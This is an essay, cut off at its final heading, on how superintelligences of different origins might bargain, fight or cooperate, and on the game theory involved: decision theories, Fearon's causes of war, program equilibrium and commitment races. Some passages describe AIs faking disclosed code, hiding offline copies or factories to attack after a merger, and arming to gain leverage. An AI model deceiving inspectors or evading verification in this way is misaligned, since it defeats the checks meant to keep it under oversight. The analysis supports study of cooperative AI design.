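# How superintelligences of different origins would deal with one another, and what that means for the design of early AIs

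## Three kinds of encounter and the ideas needed to analyse them

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including strategy and negotiation. Nobody has built one. If several ever exist, whether from rival projects on Earth or from distant civilisations, they may have to divide resources, settle disputes or plan around what the others are likely to do. Game theory and decision theory both deal with such situations. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. Decision theory is about which option is best for an agent, given its beliefs and goals, and competing decision theories differ most in cases where one agent can predict another.

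An encounter, as the term is used here, is any situation in which two superintelligences of different origin affect each other's choices. They need not meet or communicate. If one works out what a distant counterpart would do and acts differently as a result, the counterpart has influenced it.

The design of early AIs may affect how superintelligences deal with one another. Humans still design early AIs directly, and those AIs may pass traits on to the systems they help build, perhaps through a technological singularity (a period of very fast technical progress in which machines improve their successors). For example, a bargaining habit trained into a commercial product could persist in a superintelligence that negotiates over planets. If every superintelligence instead worked out from scratch how to deal with others, this question would hardly concern engineers today.

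The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) gives such traits considerable weight in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He argues that humanity probably shares the cosmos with a "cosmic host", his name for the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks the host would plausibly care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about which goals it has, and that the AI's cooperativeness might depend partly on its decision theory. The paper is a draft outline, and he offers this point as a conjecture.

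The 2022 post *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference* argues that design work on conflict between advanced AIs matters only if two conditions hold. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) First, the AIs would not always avoid damaging conflict by themselves. Second, building AIs that try to do what their overseers want is either not enough to prevent the conflict or not required for preventing it. The post describes ways both conditions could hold, such as designers locking in an architecture that cannot make credible commitments or reveal private information when a deal depends on it.

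*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a small example of how AIs with good goals might still reach a bad outcome. Two AIs jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its worse part. Humans want the service's quality to be high. Each AI's score is that quality plus 4 points if it picked the lower level, or 2 points if the two tie. At 7 and 7, both score 9. An AI that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10, so each has a reason to keep undercutting the other. The only equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither AI gains by changing only its own choice, is 0 and 0. Both AIs then score 2 and the service is worthless, even though an AI's score never differs from the service's quality by more than 4 points.

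### What the parties can see, check and enforce

Two superintelligences on one planet, built by competing companies or states, have the most means of reaching and enforcing agreements. Each can monitor the other's data centres and purchases and examine its past conduct. Messages take milliseconds, so the two can negotiate at length, but they could also fight a war too quickly for any human to interrupt. Courts and regulators may still function, and a third party may own the hardware one of the systems runs on, so outsiders may be able to help enforce promises.

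Unlike people, AIs can also let one another inspect their source code, either by reading it or by running it to see what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss programs that cooperate only with opponents whose code passes some test. They also describe a form of disarmament in which two sides take turns deleting their own options, each checking the other's last step before taking its next. This needs a schedule that never gives either side a reason to stop halfway, and determining whether one exists is computationally hard in general. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the study of mutually transparent programs to cases in which each side has private information. All of this depends on the disclosed code being the code that runs, which the literature on code-reading mostly assumes. A doctored copy would defeat the inspection, and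 so would a second system kept offline until a set date.

Expanding civilisations whose frontiers touch can check far less. Whether and when frontiers meet depends on how common civilisations are and how fast they spread. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 post that examines Bostrom's argument, distinguishes the region a civilisation controls, where it can reliably enforce outcomes, from the wider region it can only influence. Contact may happen only where two controlled regions meet, and promises about what goes on deep inside either region are then hard to verify. Suppose one civilisation promises to leave idle a weapons plant 1,000 light years behind the border. Observers at the border see the plant as it was 1,000 years ago, and would wait 2,000 years for a reply to any message they sent there. Agreements would tend to be limited to matters both sides can check at the border,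 such as who occupies which star.

There is no court out there either. Each side enforces what it can with its forces near the border, and reinforcements may be centuries away. In the post, a "norm" is a rule that holds because several parties expect one another to comply, while "domination" describes cases where the stronger party can impose a rule with negligible effort or losses.

Other agents never exchange a signal, perhaps because they are too far apart for light ever to cross between them, or because they are in different universes, if more than one exists. They cannot observe each other, check promises or punish breaches, but they can still predict each other. Influence that works through prediction or similar reasoning, without any causal signal, is called acausal influence. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld starts from the idea that an agent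 should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. He applies this idea to civilisations elsewhere in a multiverse, arguing that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for ours.

Bostrom describes a somewhat different route, in which an entity does things in its own region that a distant agent cares about, and makes them depend on how its model of that agent behaves. If the distant agent realises this, it has a reason to act as the entity would like. *What can we say about the cosmic host* rates coordination by mutual modelling as the most speculative of the mechanisms it considers. Radically different civilisations may reason too differently to model each other well, in which case their choices would be only weakly correlated.

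### The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the bargaining problem

Small games help isolate what can go wrong in these encounters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two parties, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Cooperating might mean leaving a weapons programme idle, and defecting running it in secret. The table gives the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, with A's listed first.

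| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The same reasoning applies to any payoffs that rank the outcomes for a player in this order, from best to worst: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector (Altair 2013, *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*).

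Repeated play is the usual way to sustain cooperation. Suppose that each player values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *g* of the same payoff now, and cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *g*). A single defection brings 4 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *g* ÷ (1 − *g*). Cooperation is worth at least as much when *g* is one third or more. Rivals on one planet, who deal with each other daily, can easily meet that condition. But at an interstellar border a round may last for centuries, and agents that never exchange a signal have no record of past rounds to react to.

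Chicken has a different structure. Two AIs send fleets towards the same star, and each can yield or press on.

| | B yields | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here each side wants to press on if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will press on. In two of the equilibria one side yields and the other presses on, and each side prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third, each presses on with probability 1/3, so that neither can gain by favouring one choice, and the fleets collide one time in nine. An AI that can show that its fleet cannot turn back will get the star unless the other has done the same, so both have a reason to bind themselves early.

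Most real disputes allow more than two options per side. Economists call a situation a bargaining problem when several agreements would be better for both sides than conflict, but each side prefers a different one. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources worth 100. War would destroy 20, and A would on average win 60% of the remaining 80. The disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get if they fight, is therefore 48 for A and 32 for B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. If they evenly split the 20 that war would have destroyed, A gets 48 + 10 = 58 and B gets 32 + 10 = 42. The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war. When each side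 values every unit equally, this gives the same answer, because the product is largest when both gain 10.

Other rules sound just as fair. A could argue that because it would win 60% of whatever survives a war, it should get 60% of the whole, a 60-40 split. B could argue for 50-50, which also beats war for both. Suppose A will not accept less than 60 and B will not accept less than 42. Their demands add up to 102, so if neither moves, they fight and lose 20 units over a disagreement about 2. Unlike the parties in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who fail because each gains by cheating, A and B can end up fighting even if both are honest and each prefers the other's proposal to war.

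The figure of 48 also depends on an unstated assumption about A's attitude to risk. If the war is all or nothing, A has a 60% chance of taking the full 80. If four times the resources are only twice as valuable to A, it would accept a certain 28.8 instead of that gamble. B would accept a certain 12.8 instead of its 40% chance if it has the same tastes, so the range of acceptable deals is very wide. Bostrom thinks human values are like this. Most people would rather have one galaxy for sure than a 1% chance of a hundred.

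If twice the resources were instead four times as valuable to each AI, A would want about 62 to stay at peace and B about 51, so no division of 100 would satisfy both. This is close to one of the possibilities in the 2022 post, conflict that the AIs themselves do not consider costly. Even here, both could do better than war by drawing lots for the undamaged 100, with a 60% chance for A and 40% for B. But someone or something would have to make sure that the loser then handed everything over.

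The disagreement point depends on the kind of encounter. When both sides are on one planet, they can estimate it from fairly recent information. At a frontier, they have to rely on light that left the other side long ago, so two honest parties may reach quite different estimates. Agents that never exchange a signal cannot fight a war, so disagreement between them just means that each uses its own region for its own ends and ignores what the other values.

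### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

So far, neither side has seen the other's choice in advance. But a superintelligence might be able to predict its counterpart rather well, and the standard test case for that is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is shown a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she expected the agent to take only that box.

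Four decision theories matter here, and under all of them the agent maximises expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, then adds the results. It picks the option with the highest total. The theories differ over what "if it takes the option" means.

- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks which act would be the best news about the world.
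- Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent imagines changing its act, lets everything that the act causes change too, and holds the rest fixed.
- Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent compares whole policies, rules that assign an act to every possible observation. It judges them with the probabilities that it had before it observed anything.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent imagines changing the output of its decision procedure, and with it everything that depends on that output, including what other systems compute when they run or model the same procedure.

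Write *p* for the CDT agent's own estimate of the chance that the opaque box is full.

| Theory | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| CDT | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | both |
| UDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

An agent that takes only the opaque box gets $990,000 on average, from a 99% chance of $1 million. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she usually leaves the opaque box empty. CDT agents therefore get $11,000 on average, which is the sure $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million.

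An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about what a counterpart that predicts it has already done. An FDT agent treats the counterpart as running a second instance of the agent's own reasoning. Altair illustrates the FDT view with two calculating machines, one built by Mayan engineers and one in Song Dynasty China, that multiply the same pair of six-digit numbers, though their makers never had contact. Anyone who reads a digit of the answer off one machine learns the same digit on the other, because both compute the same mathematical fact. Altair adds that the machines could just as well belong to two alien species.

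A CDT agent treats the prediction as a settled fact that its act cannot change, but it can still have a reason to cooperate with a predictor that simulates it. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which one player can give another $10, the gift triples on the way, and the recipient may send some of it back. Suppose the giver first simulates the recipient. A recipient that receives $30 cannot be sure that it is the real one. If it is the simulation, sending money back causes the giver to make the real gift, so even a CDT agent has a reason to send some back. This argument does not apply to a predictor that forecasts by general reasoning instead of simulation.

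EDT agents act differently from UDT and FDT agents once they have seen what the other side did. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride in return for $1,000 once they reach town. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would not pay, because paying would then only lose them money. They know this in the desert, so they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. UDT and FDT agents would pay. On average, an agent that would pay loses the equivalent of about $11,000, compared with $990,000 for one that would not. A deal between superintelligences with no court to enforce it may well work the same way, with one side acting first and the other then deciding whether to keep its word.

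Such a disposition can lead a UDT agent to accept a loss knowingly. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks the agent for $100. On heads she pays it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent pays on tails, even though it then knows that it will get nothing in return. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it, is similar. An observation changes which output of its procedure the agent imagines setting, but the agent does not condition on having made the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which they say matters in some problems with several agents.

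The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin. Let *q* be the probability that the counterpart makes the same choice as the agent. With the payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0 from the table above, an EDT agent values cooperation at 3*q* and defection at 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, so it cooperates when *q* is above two thirds. A CDT agent defects at any *q*. UDT and FDT agents consider why the choices match and disregard a merely statistical link. Copies of one program would easily meet the conditions for cooperating under EDT, UDT or FDT. Two superintelligences of different origin might not, unless both had independently arrived at much the same way of deciding.

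Philosophers have not settled which theory is correct. Defenders of CDT, such as James Joyce, hold that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent should not regret having been the kind she punishes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards a predicted choice, whatever reasoning led to it, and that any agent is free to make that choice. They add that a CDT agent with advance notice would bind itself to take one box, which is an awkward result for a theory of rational choice. EDT has trouble with a case in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer. FDT gives more attractive answers in these cases, but applying it requires working out what would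 follow if a fixed procedure had a different output from the one it must have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to program an FDT agent, but a weaker objection to FDT's verdicts.

### Commitments, threats and baselines

A commitment is a binding restriction an agent places on its own later choices or its successors'. Examples are the fleet that cannot turn back and a published program that its owner can no longer edit. A CDT agent needs a device like these because it will otherwise do whatever best serves its goals at the time. It has reason to look for one, or to change how it decides, as soon as it expects to meet good predictors. UDT and FDT agents often don't need one, because if the other side can predict that they will act as they would have bound themselves to act, the effect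 is much the same.

A threat is a conditional promise to do something harmful to the other side, made to extract a concession. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on the baseline against which a demand is judged. In the 100-unit example, suppose A announces that it will take 65 or fight, which would leave B with 35 if B gives in. Compared with war, which leaves B with 32, A's offer improves B's position by 3. Compared with an even split of the savings from avoiding war, which gives B 42, A is using the prospect of war to take 7. If each side peacefully holds 50 today, A is taking 15.

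One natural test is to ask what A would do if it had no hope of influencing B. Suppose that A holds 40 today. War would bring it 48, so it would attack anyway. Its refusal to stay at peace for less than 48 is therefore a hard offer, which only reports its interests. But suppose A demands 65, B offers 58, and A fights. A ends up with 48, which is 10 less than B offered. It would do that only to enforce the larger demand, so the part of the demand above 48 rests on a threat. If A instead holds 50 today, war would leave it 2 worse off, so the whole announcement is a threat.

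The test is helpful, but A can manipulate it. If A builds weapons that raise its expected share of the spoils from 60% to 70%, war would give A 56 and B 24, and an even split of the savings would give them 66 and 34. A gains 8 from weapons it never fires, and it can truthfully say that it prefers war to anything below 56. B may feel that the weapons themselves were the threat. But that claim takes a world in which A never built them as the baseline, and A can answer that the baseline should then leave out B's defences too.

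How an AI defines a threat affects which deals it accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents resist extortion in blackmail problems, and a designer might want an AI that never gives in to threats. Such an AI must first decide which demands count as threats. If it sets the baseline at 50 and 50, and its counterpart sets it at the expected result of a war, each can sincerely regard the other as the aggressor and turn down a deal that both prefer to fighting. The problem is worse for agents that never exchange a signal, because the natural baseline between them is what each would have done in its own region if it had never considered the other, and neither can observe that.

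## The view that they would reach a deal without fighting

If A and B fight over the 100 units, they end up with only 80 between them. The winner would have preferred to get the same result without a war, and both sides know this before the war starts. In the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant concluded that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on how the war would probably end and divide the resources in that proportion.

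*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, states the underlying argument mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that A wins a war whose winner takes the whole prize, and let *c*A and *c*B be the value each side would lose by fighting, whoever wins, as fractions of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, A prefers any peaceful share above *p* − *c*A to war, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. These limits are *c*A + *c*B apart, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting would destroy anything of value to either side. In the 100-unit example, the range runs from 48 to 68, and its width of 20 equals what war would destroy. Wars between superintelligences might be extremely destructive, which would make the range wider.

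Fearon asked why states with rational leaders still fight instead of reaching a deal. He mainly blames private information and the inability to commit, and treats indivisible goods as a minor cause. The case for peace between superintelligences depends on how many of these causes they would avoid.

### Private information

Two sides can fail to find a deal they both accept if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A expects to win 75% of the 80 units that survive a war, while B expects to win 55% of them. A then wants at least 60 and B at least 44, which add up to more than the 100 units they have to divide. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so such a disagreement must come from information that only one side has. Both would gain by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

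War is possible even if they agree on each side's odds of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. War is worth 48 to A, and only B knows how much a war would hurt it. A thinks there is a 60% chance that war is worth 32 to B and a 40% chance that it is worth 42. A makes one final demand, and they fight if B refuses. If A asks for 58, B accepts in either case. If A asks for 68, B accepts only if war is worth 32 to it, so A gets 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 48 = 60 on average. That is more than 58, so A does better by asking for 68 and running a 40% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that war is worth 42 to it, because it would say the same if war were worth 32. Fearon proves that in games like this one, announcements that don't themselves change what a deal or a war is worth to either side leave the risk of war unchanged, as long as A doesn't pick its demands at random.

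Superintelligences may be able to show each other evidence instead of just making claims. If B can open its records to inspection, it will do so when war is worth 42 to it, and A will then ask for only 58. If B shows nothing, A can infer that war is worth 32 to B, ask for 68 and get it. Superintelligences should also reason better than human leaders do. Fearon suggests that disagreements about military strength may come more from limited reasoning than from secrets. He knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning because an adversary stood firm, but a superintelligence would almost certainly make that inference.

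However, some secrets lose their value when revealed. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and a plan based on it, but revealing the plan to the Russians might have ruined it. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's defences would be in the same position, since the rival would repair the flaw as soon as it learned of it.

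Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested two ways around this. B could promise A a larger share if some agreed procedure confirms that A has an advantage. Or the two could fight a small war over 1% of the resources, or a simulated war, and treat the result as binding. Both ideas work only if the two can make binding promises. After A exploits the flaw in a trial war, for example, B can fix it and then has a strong reason to ignore the result.

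Not every secret leads to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Superintelligences that still had a few secrets might settle nearly all their disputes but occasionally go to war.

### The inability to commit

Fearon's second cause can lead to war even between parties that know everything about each other. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a peaceful life to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

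In the 100-unit example, suppose that A would win 75% of the remaining 80 units if it struck first, and 45% if B struck first. Striking first is then worth 60 units to A and 44 to B. The total is 104, so under any division of the 100 units, at least one side would do better with a surprise attack. Both would still prefer many of these divisions to a war in which they attack at the same time, which is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages between states are rarely this large and usually just narrow the range of workable deals. They might well be larger between AIs that could disable each other's computers within seconds.

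Shifts of power cause a related problem. Suppose A's expected share of the spoils will rise from 60% to 90% next year. War would then leave A with 72 and B with 8, and an even split of the savings from avoiding war would give B 18. B can get 32 by fighting today. A would gladly promise B 42 permanently, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that B fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect an attack.

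In his model of this, the two sides divide a prize anew in every period, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance from the next period onwards, and *d* the value that each side places on a payoff next period as a fraction of the same payoff now. B attacks immediately if

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B × (1 − *d*)²

For a very patient agent, *d* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. Almost any lasting decline in its relative strength is enough to make it attack, because it suffers the damage of the war once but keeps the benefits permanently. Superintelligences may plan over very long periods, and one that is improving itself might overtake a rival within weeks. They could therefore be more prone than states to war for this reason.

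Fearon also writes that a side that is growing stronger can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as some European states did when they let rivals make compensating gains. For an AI, this could mean handing over computing hardware.

But the two AIs may be bargaining over the hardware itself, in which case each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because it didn't trust Stalin to stop there. According to Fearon, rational parties fight over something that affects military strength only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the military odds abruptly. Computing hardware and energy can be divided into small amounts, so AIs might trade them in instalments too small to change the odds abruptly.

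Indivisible goods seem the least worrying of the three causes. Fearon notes that side payments, links to other issues or lotteries can make almost anything divisible. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. This is plausible because the lottery for the undamaged 100 units is better than war for both sides, provided that the loser hands everything over.

This argument treats each side as a single decision-maker, an assumption Fearon makes deliberately. If superintelligences have owners who would gain from a war while others suffered the losses, those owners could want a war even if it wasted resources overall.

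### Merging into a joint successor

One proposal in the LessWrong discussion would remove the parties who might break the deal. The two AIs first bargain over the design of a new AI. They build it at a site that both can monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and then shut down. The successor maximises a weighted sum of their goals,

*w* × (value to A) + (1 − *w*) × (value to B)

with *w* set by bargaining, in the light of what each side could have gained by fighting. A successor like this wouldn't need to guard a border, and it could put each resource to whichever use best served the combined goal.

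The weights can't simply be read off the odds of a war. Suppose A and B agree to split the savings from avoiding war evenly, so that A should get 58 units and B 42. Setting *w* to 0.58 produces this division if each doubling of an AI's share is worth the same amount to it. But if every unit is worth as much as the last, each one adds 0.58 to the weighted sum when it goes to A and 0.42 when it goes to B, so the successor would use all 100 units for A's goals. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between all divisions. To get the intended result, the designers would have to write the shares into the successor directly, or draw lots for whose goals it pursues, with a 58% chance for A.

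A deal based on what each side could win by fighting also rewards an AI for preparing to fight. In the earlier example, weapons that raised A's expected share of the spoils to 70% got it 8 more units in the deal. Suppose that building these weapons takes 5 units, and that B can use 5 units to build weapons that reduce A's share by ten percentage points. The table shows what A and B each have after splitting the savings evenly, minus what they used for weapons.

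| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 58, 42 | 50, 45 |
| A arms | 61, 34 | 53, 37 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and both end up 5 worse off. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the arming wastes half as much as the war would have.

An AI can even gain from weapons that wouldn't improve its own position in a war. If A builds a device that would destroy 20 of the 32 units B could otherwise expect from war, then war is worth 48 to A and 12 to B. Avoiding war would save 40 units, and splitting these evenly would give A a total of 68.

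The participant who defended the merger replied that the AIs would merge before any arms race, and would take its predicted losses into account when they bargained. This works in the example, where an arms race would leave A with 53 and B with 37. If they avoid it and split the 10 units saved equally, they are back at 58 and 42. But it works only if they start negotiating before either has armed and neither can arm in secret during the talks. Rival projects on Earth could spend years building up their strength before their AIs negotiate, and civilisations that meet at a frontier will already have built whatever weapons they have.

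### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

AIs that prefer to remain separate could try to make their promises credible by showing each other their code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the others before acting. For a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, he proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

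With the payoffs from before, if both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program, the texts differ, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

CDT agents can cooperate in this way too. A submits its program before B's program reads it, so A's choice has an ordinary causal effect on what B's program does. If A expects B to submit the matching program, A will submit the same text, because doing so causes B's program to cooperate and gives A a payoff of 3 rather than 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that standard game theory is enough to analyse such games from the standpoint of whoever submits the programs.

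The program must bind the agent, however. A CDT agent that was still free to choose after the other side had read its code would defect, and the other side could see that in the code. Kosoy's *Superrationality in arbitrary games* proposes a type of equilibrium that can similarly be read as the result of play between transparent CDT agents with a restricted ability to modify themselves. An early AI's decision theory may therefore matter less here than whether it can bind itself in a way that others can check. The players may still not choose the cooperative programs, because if both submit a program that always defects, neither can do better by switching alone.

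Matching texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the program would defect against a copy of itself whose code had one extra comment. Two AIs from rival companies, let alone from different planets, would never have identical code.

Another approach is for a program to simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and the ones above it copy that. A program that always defects would get only about 1.03 on average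 against it. Oesterheld compares this program with tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this general kind can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, unless they share a source of random numbers.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. As long as these axioms don't lead to false conclusions, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

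When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, breaks the deadlock. It applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each then cooperates, so the statement is true.
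3. Peano Arithmetic can establish step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different axioms. This is a large advance over requiring their texts to match, because cooperation depends on how a program behaves.

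FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw, since FairBot could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting against these programs. Their PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. An AI trained to cooperate whatever the other side does may therefore get worse treatment from a PrudentBot than one whose cooperation depends on how the other side behaves.

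Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that searching for such proofs could take an impractical amount of computation, and people who write programs for real contests tend to use cruder methods. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants searched the other program for a piece of text that was supposed to show that it would cooperate, though anyone could have put the same text in a program that defects.

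### Proving which code is running

A proof about a program is only useful if that program controls what the other side does. Barasz and colleagues say the most artificial part of their setup is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. An AI could send its counterpart the code of a FairBot and control its fleet with a different program.

A cheat would lie about whether the code it has disclosed is the code in charge, because faking the proof itself would be much harder. Each AI can write its own simple checker to go through a formal proof line by line. Ruling out a lie about the code requires physical evidence, such as access to the other side's machines and a way to read their memory while they run. Another difficulty is that the behaviour of today's AI systems depends mostly on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove from these how a system would act in a negotiation. Designers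 who want later AIs to be able to use such methods might have to build the part that makes commitments as a separate component, simple enough for outsiders to verify.

*Self-modification as a game theory problem* compares cooperation with self-modification. In both cases an AI wants another system to serve its goals, but it can't fully understand a system as powerful and complex as itself. An AI that builds its own successor at least knows which code it has installed, and can test the successor in an environment it controls. It has neither advantage with a foreign AI, which could have written its code to pass inspection.

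This is a good argument for building a joint successor. Both sides watch the construction from the beginning, so neither has to prove anything about its own code. They still need to check the design, because the more capable side might hide a flaw in it, and to confirm that each has handed everything over to the successor.

The final shutdown is also risky, because an AI that waits a moment longer than the other could seize what the other gave up. When a sceptic raised this problem in the LessWrong discussion, the participant who proposed the merger replied that humans wouldn't have to work out a very secure merging process themselves, because an AI could devise one. Gradual transfer reduces the problem. If A and B take turns handing over 1 unit at a time, neither can get more than about 1 unit ahead by stopping, and whichever stopped would face both its rival and a successor that already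 holds part of the resources. But this only works for resources that both sides know about. An AI that has hidden a factory, or a copy of itself that will start up later, can attack after its rival has gone. Inspectors might find such things on Earth, but they would be very unlikely to find them deep inside a distant civilisation's territory.

### Agreeing on which deal

Even if A and B can read each other's true code and bind themselves to anything, they still have to choose one of the many deals that both prefer to war. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any outcome the players could jointly bring about, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. If war is the worst that A and B can do to each other, this includes every division that gives A between 48 and 68.

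Reading each other's code doesn't help them choose. A might submit a program that fights unless it gets 60, and B one that fights unless it gets 42. Each program can read the other perfectly and prove that they will fight, but they still fight. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. In games more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma, they write, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no guidance on how to solve it. They expect bargaining to be even harder with three or more parties, for example if a majority must agree on how to divide a prize.

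Greater intelligence might not help either. A and B might agree exactly on how a war would end and still disagree about which rule to use to divide the 20 units they would save by avoiding it.

Optimists can answer that no sensible agent would lose 20 units in a quarrel over 2. This is convincing if both sides can still adjust their demands after seeing that they conflict, for instance with programs that fall back on a second offer, but less so if they had to fix their demands while still uncertain what the other would ask for. And if A is confident that B would give up 2 units to avoid a war, A has a reason to make itself unable to give way.

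## The view that early commitments could lock them into conflict

B has the same reason to make itself unable to give way. If both do so, their demands may clash and neither will be able to back down, even though both can see that a war would be wasteful. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents could come under pressure to commit themselves as early as possible, before learning what the others have committed to. He calls this a commitment race.

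Kokotajlo first dated the idea to 2016, then corrected this to 2009, when Wei Dai proposed UDT. He credits Dai, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with describing the version in which the agents bargain by predicting each other. In the 2009 discussions, one participant considered whether an agent could gain an advantage by using less computing power than its opponents. The answer was that this might fail against opponents that reason the same way, because they would decide to use less too.

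The philosopher Derek Parfit described a related problem in 1984. He imagined people who can read each other's intentions and never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. If one of them becomes certain to carry out any threat she makes, she can refuse to cooperate unless she gets the largest share of the benefits, and the others will give it to her.

### How the less informed side can win

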